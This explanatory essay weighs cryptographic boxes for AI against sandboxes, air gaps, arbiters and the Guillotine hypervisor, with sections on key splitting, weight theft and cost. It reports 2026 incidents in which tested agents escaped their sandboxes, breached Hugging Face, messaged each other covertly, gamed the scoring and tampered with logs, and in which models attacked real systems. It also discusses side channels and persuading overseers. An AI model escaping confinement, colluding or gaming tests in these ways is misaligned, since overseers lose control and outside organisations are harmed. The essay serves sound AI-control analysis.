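The proposal to split the key among different states or institutions would make it harder for any one of them to misuse the AI. It could also help with verification, since inspectors with some of the pieces could agree with the other holders to decrypt a suspicious run. But the holders would have to agree on the questions and on what counts as a pass, and governments that want different things from the AI may not. If any three of five holders could decrypt the answers, three allied states could shut out the other two, while requiring all five would let any one of them block every answer. Institutions without a piece of the key would have to trust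 those that had one.

Splitting the key also doesn't control copies of the AI that were never encrypted. A developer who trained the model in plaintext could keep the original and run it without anyone's permission, and the other key holders could not prove that no such copy exists.

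## How much safety the encryption adds to ordinary isolation

Running an AI in a cryptographic box takes thousands of times more computing and hides the AI from the people in charge. That is worthwhile only if the encryption stops something that ordinary isolation doesn't.

The cheapest option is a software sandbox, a restricted environment on an ordinary computer where other software controls which files and connections a program can use. An air-gapped computer has no network connection, so people have to carry data to and from it. Its owners can add an arbiter and read only the answers that pass its check. The table compares these set-ups with a cryptographic box that uses the same arbiter.

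| Does it stop... | Software sandbox | Air-gapped computer | Air gap and arbiter | Cryptographic box and arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Only if the software has no flaws and the settings are right | Yes, unless someone connects it | Yes, unless someone connects it | Yes, even if someone connects the host |
| Flaws in the isolating software | No | Partly: the AI may take over that computer, but no others | Partly: the AI may also attack the arbiter | Yes |
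| Physical emissions | No | Only with shielding | Only with shielding | Yes for the host, but the key holder's computer needs shielding |
| Harmful answers | No | No | Only those the arbiter's test catches | Only those the arbiter's test catches |
| Theft of the weights | No | Partly: a thief needs physical access | Partly: a thief needs physical access | Yes for the host's copy, if the key stays secret |
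| A careless operator | No | Partly | Partly | Partly: a stray connection does no harm, but misuse of the key does |

### What only the encryption stops

The encryption doesn't protect against harmful answers, since the arbiter accepts the same answers with or without it. It also adds little protection against network access if the machine is truly air-gapped.

Encryption prevents the AI from taking over the machine it runs on. The AI can't choose any of the instructions that the host carries out, so it can't exploit bugs in the operating system. On an air-gapped computer without encryption, an AI that finds such a bug could change the arbiter's verdict or send an answer that hijacks the arbiter. The owners can make this much harder by running a short, formally verified arbiter on a second computer.

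The encryption also protects against leaks through the host's emissions, including kinds that nobody has discovered, whereas a shielded room blocks only the kinds its builders tested for. It prevents the people who run the host from reading or copying a usable version of the AI, which the operators of an air-gapped computer can do.

An air-gapped computer in a shielded room, with a verified arbiter on a separate machine and trustworthy staff, is therefore nearly as safe as a cryptographic box. The remaining difference matters most for an AI that is far better than people at finding channels, though the AI systems that left their test environments in 2026 did not need that ability to do so.

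### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents were taking a test of hacking skill in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that had some access, and the agents exploited flaws in it to get online. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

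The agents also used the service to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel within a week. They found a way to cheat on the whole test in four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. The extra work gained them nothing because, according to OpenAI, the scoring program never made the additional check they were trying to get past.

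OpenAI's staff also missed chances to stop the agents. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI has programs that monitor its models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

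The agents did all of this through network access, so a real air gap would have protected Hugging Face without any encryption. A cryptographic box would also have protected it, and would have kept the agents from communicating with each other. On an air-gapped cluster, 1,200 agents could still exchange messages through a shared service. Under encryption, the host can evaluate each agent's circuit separately, so nothing one agent writes becomes another's input.

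However, a box would also have disabled the monitoring that OpenAI thinks would have caught the agents. The makers would have had to run the monitor under encryption, which limits what it can report.

### The breaches Anthropic disclosed

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. In six of them, its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 30 July 2026).

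These models reached the internet through a connection left open by a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm that helped with the tests, not by breaking out. Their instructions said that they had no internet access. The earliest breach was in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything. By September the count had risen to four incidents, all in tests built by the same firm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

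The three models in the July report reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and kept attacking it. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest model, which Anthropic was using only for research, eventually stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. Still, the first two suggest that an AI that believes it is confined may do things it would otherwise avoid, and those actions do real damage if the confinement has failed.

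Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Encryption protects well against this kind of mistake. If someone accidentally connects a box's host to the internet, the AI can't use the connection, because the host runs a fixed circuit and the output is ciphertext. An air gap works only while nobody makes a connection, and people can be wrong about whether one exists.

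A careless key holder could still decrypt the wrong thing, but only by actively doing so, whereas the open connection in Anthropic's tests caused harm because nobody checked it.

### Putting an agent in a box

Both companies were testing agents, which usually need to see the result of one action before choosing the next. To let an encrypted agent use a real system, the key holder would have to decrypt each action, carry it out and encrypt the result.

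Even a short list of permitted actions would let the agent send out a lot of information. Suppose the arbiter allows 15 actions and treats anything else as a failure. Each step then has 16 possible outcomes and carries up to four bits, so 64 steps can carry 256 bits. When a reader asked how many bits a superintelligence could safely send, Terrisse thought 256 would be too many, even if people examined them thoroughly. Agents normally write free-form commands, and a single one may contain more than 256 bits. If the key holder decrypted and ran every command, the agent would have much the same contact with the world as it would in a sandbox.

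The alternative is to encrypt the target as well. The host would run the agent and a simulated network of computers under the same key, and the agent's actions would affect only the simulation. A hacking test suits this arrangement because the agent has to find a secret string, which an arbiter can check exactly. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, so if the arbiter added up the encrypted results and released only the total, that total would have 899 possible values and carry less than ten bits. The testers would learn how capable the model was without giving it access to a real system.

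Simulating a computer under homomorphic encryption would be extremely slow, because simulated computers constantly look things up in memory, and these lookups are slow under encryption. Even if the slowdown were only 10,000-fold, a task that takes an hour without encryption would take more than a year.

The testers would also learn less than OpenAI did. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had answered correctly before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. OpenAI could work out from the agents' reasoning that they turned to riskier methods when stuck. In a boxed test, the testers would see only a score, and a cheat would count as a success if the arbiter checked only the secret string.

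### Designs that keep the AI visible

OpenAI responded to the attack by strengthening ordinary isolation. It is separating risky programs further from one another and from the internet, so that a single flaw in a shared service can't let a program escape. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. All of these measures depend on people or programs being able to read what the AI is doing.

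*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new hardware along the same lines for a hypervisor, which is software that controls another program's access to a computer. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor and the program it controls share a processor, so the program can learn about the hypervisor from traces such as timing. Guillotine gives them separate processor cores and separate memory. The AI's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory and can't reach the network or any other device directly. To use a device, the AI leaves a request in a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out.

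The hypervisor can also pause the AI, read or change anything in its memory, and prevent it from adding new code. It passes what it sees to a misbehaviour detector, which can raise the AI's isolation level. There are six levels:

1. In standard operation, the AI can use the connections it has permission for.
2. On probation, the hypervisor restricts those connections or records more of what the AI does.
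3. When severed, the AI can't communicate, but people can still examine its memory.
4. When offline, the machine has no power, and switches have disconnected its cables.
5. Decapitation damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them before the AI can run again.
6. Immolation destroys the machine and the equipment around it, for example by fire or flooding.

Seven administrators share control of the isolation. Any three can tighten it, but relaxing it takes five. A 5-of-7 key would give a cryptographic box a similar balance, because any five holders could release an answer and any three could block it.

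Guillotine and a cryptographic box are opposites in visibility. Guillotine's overseers can read everything, and they try to keep the AI from learning how the hypervisor works in case it finds a flaw. An AI in a cryptographic box may know the whole design and the public key. Guillotine removes many side channels between programs on the same computer, but its processors work on plaintext, so their power use and radio emissions still depend on what the AI is computing.

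Guillotine also relies on its detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Christiano's proposal relies on its arbiter in a similar way, except that a detector has to recognise misbehaviour in progress. In the Hugging Face case, a good detector could have led to the agents being disconnected early. Guillotine's rule that its hypervisors refuse to connect to one another would not have been enough, because the agents left their messages on a service they all had permission to use.

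In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their report for RAND, an American research organisation, on defending against a superintelligence that is already at large. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment, adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. The encryption in this example keeps a secret from the AI, whereas a cryptographic box uses encryption to keep the AI's own activity from reaching anyone else.

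Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope these defences will force an attacker to use more resources and make attacks easier to detect, because even a superintelligence would be subject to physics and the limits of computation. They don't expect any of the defences to be perfect. Their view is a hypothesis, and people have already defeated some of the measures they recommend. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, reached equipment in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection.

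They also recommend requiring several people to approve important actions, since an AI can't be sure of persuading any one of them. If it had an independent 20% chance of persuading each of Guillotine's seven administrators, it would persuade at least five about 0.5% of the time. But colleagues with similar training and worries might all fall for the same argument, and the real risk would then be much closer to 20%.

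### Keeping the weights from thieves

Isolation that contains an AI does not necessarily protect it from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND study to argue that private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, and gives this as a reason for government involvement.

 

Mickens and colleagues describe the study's five levels of security. From the second level up, the weights stay on servers and off personal devices. At the top two levels, the model runs inside secure hardware. The physical attacks of 2025 showed that such hardware can fail.

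Homomorphic encryption protects the host's copy better than any of these measures. A thief or dishonest employee who takes everything on the host gets only ciphertext. The theft is also harder to hide. In plaintext, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. The encrypted weights, at 72 terabytes or more, would take almost a week.

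The encryption leaves several ways to steal the model. Developers would almost certainly train it in plaintext, so a thief could take it before they encrypted it or steal an unencrypted copy they kept. A thief who stole the ciphertext could wait for the cipher to be broken or try to obtain the key. And a company that sells ordinary access to the same model has to keep unencrypted weights on its servers, where the box doesn't protect them.

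### Who would pay for it

*FHE Can't Save Us* argues that developers would not adopt cryptographic boxes even if the technology worked. Investors fund AI because they expect companies to sell it, and a box restricts what a company can sell, so the companies most able to build one have the strongest reasons not to. According to the post, training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a tenfold slowdown from encryption would raise the computing cost of a $100 million training run to $1 billion. The post concludes that no company would do this voluntarily and that governments currently lack the coordination to require it.

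The events of 2026 partly support this. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, moved staff to security work and accepted what it called significant costs and delays. So a developer will give up time and money for safety after a serious incident. But OpenAI chose safeguards that let it keep developing and selling agents, and a box would not allow that.

A developer who encrypts only a finished model avoids the training cost, but has little reason to box a model they trust enough to sell and must give up the income from one they don't. A box makes most commercial sense when a single answer would be valuable enough to justify the whole project.

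Mickens and colleagues expect Guillotine to raise costs too, and they want regulators to require it for the riskiest models. They also suggest a safe harbour, which would reduce a company's legal liability if it followed the rules and its AI still caused harm. Lawmakers could offer the same protection for using a cryptographic box, but it would have to be worth far more to cover the cost of the extra computing.

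### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree less about the encryption than their conclusions suggest. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano wrote, "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine." He thought a proof that the quarantine works would hold unless its assumptions about computing were false. Terrisse thought even a box with such a proof had only about a 5% chance of containing a superintelligence.

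These views are compatible, because Christiano was describing what follows from the assumptions and Terrisse was guessing how often a real system would satisfy them. Terrisse offered no calculation for his figure, which was for a box based on Liang's quantum scheme. The leak he later found in that scheme supports his doubts about proofs checked only on paper. *FHE Can't Save Us* accepts the theory but objects to the overhead.

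Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more deeply about what a confined AI is good for. Yudkowsky doubted that people could use one to obtain a friendly AI, and Christiano fell back on asking it questions with checkable answers. Christiano hoped to show at least that putting an AI in a box might not be catastrophic, though he no longer endorses the proposal.

Terrisse sees a box only as a precaution. He wouldn't approve of a team that planned to run a superintelligence in one, even if the team decrypted nothing. He thinks that if there is plenty of time before anyone builds a superintelligence, work on giving AI good goals is more promising than work on confining it.

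One of Christiano's readers went further, arguing that people were bound to overlook something, so "the winning move is not to play". Another replied that deciding to develop a theory of quarantines is separate from deciding to use one. That distinction helps explain why the idea has lasted. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda (2018), Steven Byrnes's series on the safety of brain-like AI (2022) and a list of core AI safety problems by the researcher davidad (2023) all link to Christiano's post, though they don't necessarily endorse it by doing so.

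*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that confined AIs that only answer questions are strictly safer than AIs that can act freely, but still not particularly safe, because they could manipulate people or make people dependent on them. Better encryption would not change that assessment, since both dangers come from answers that people have chosen to read.
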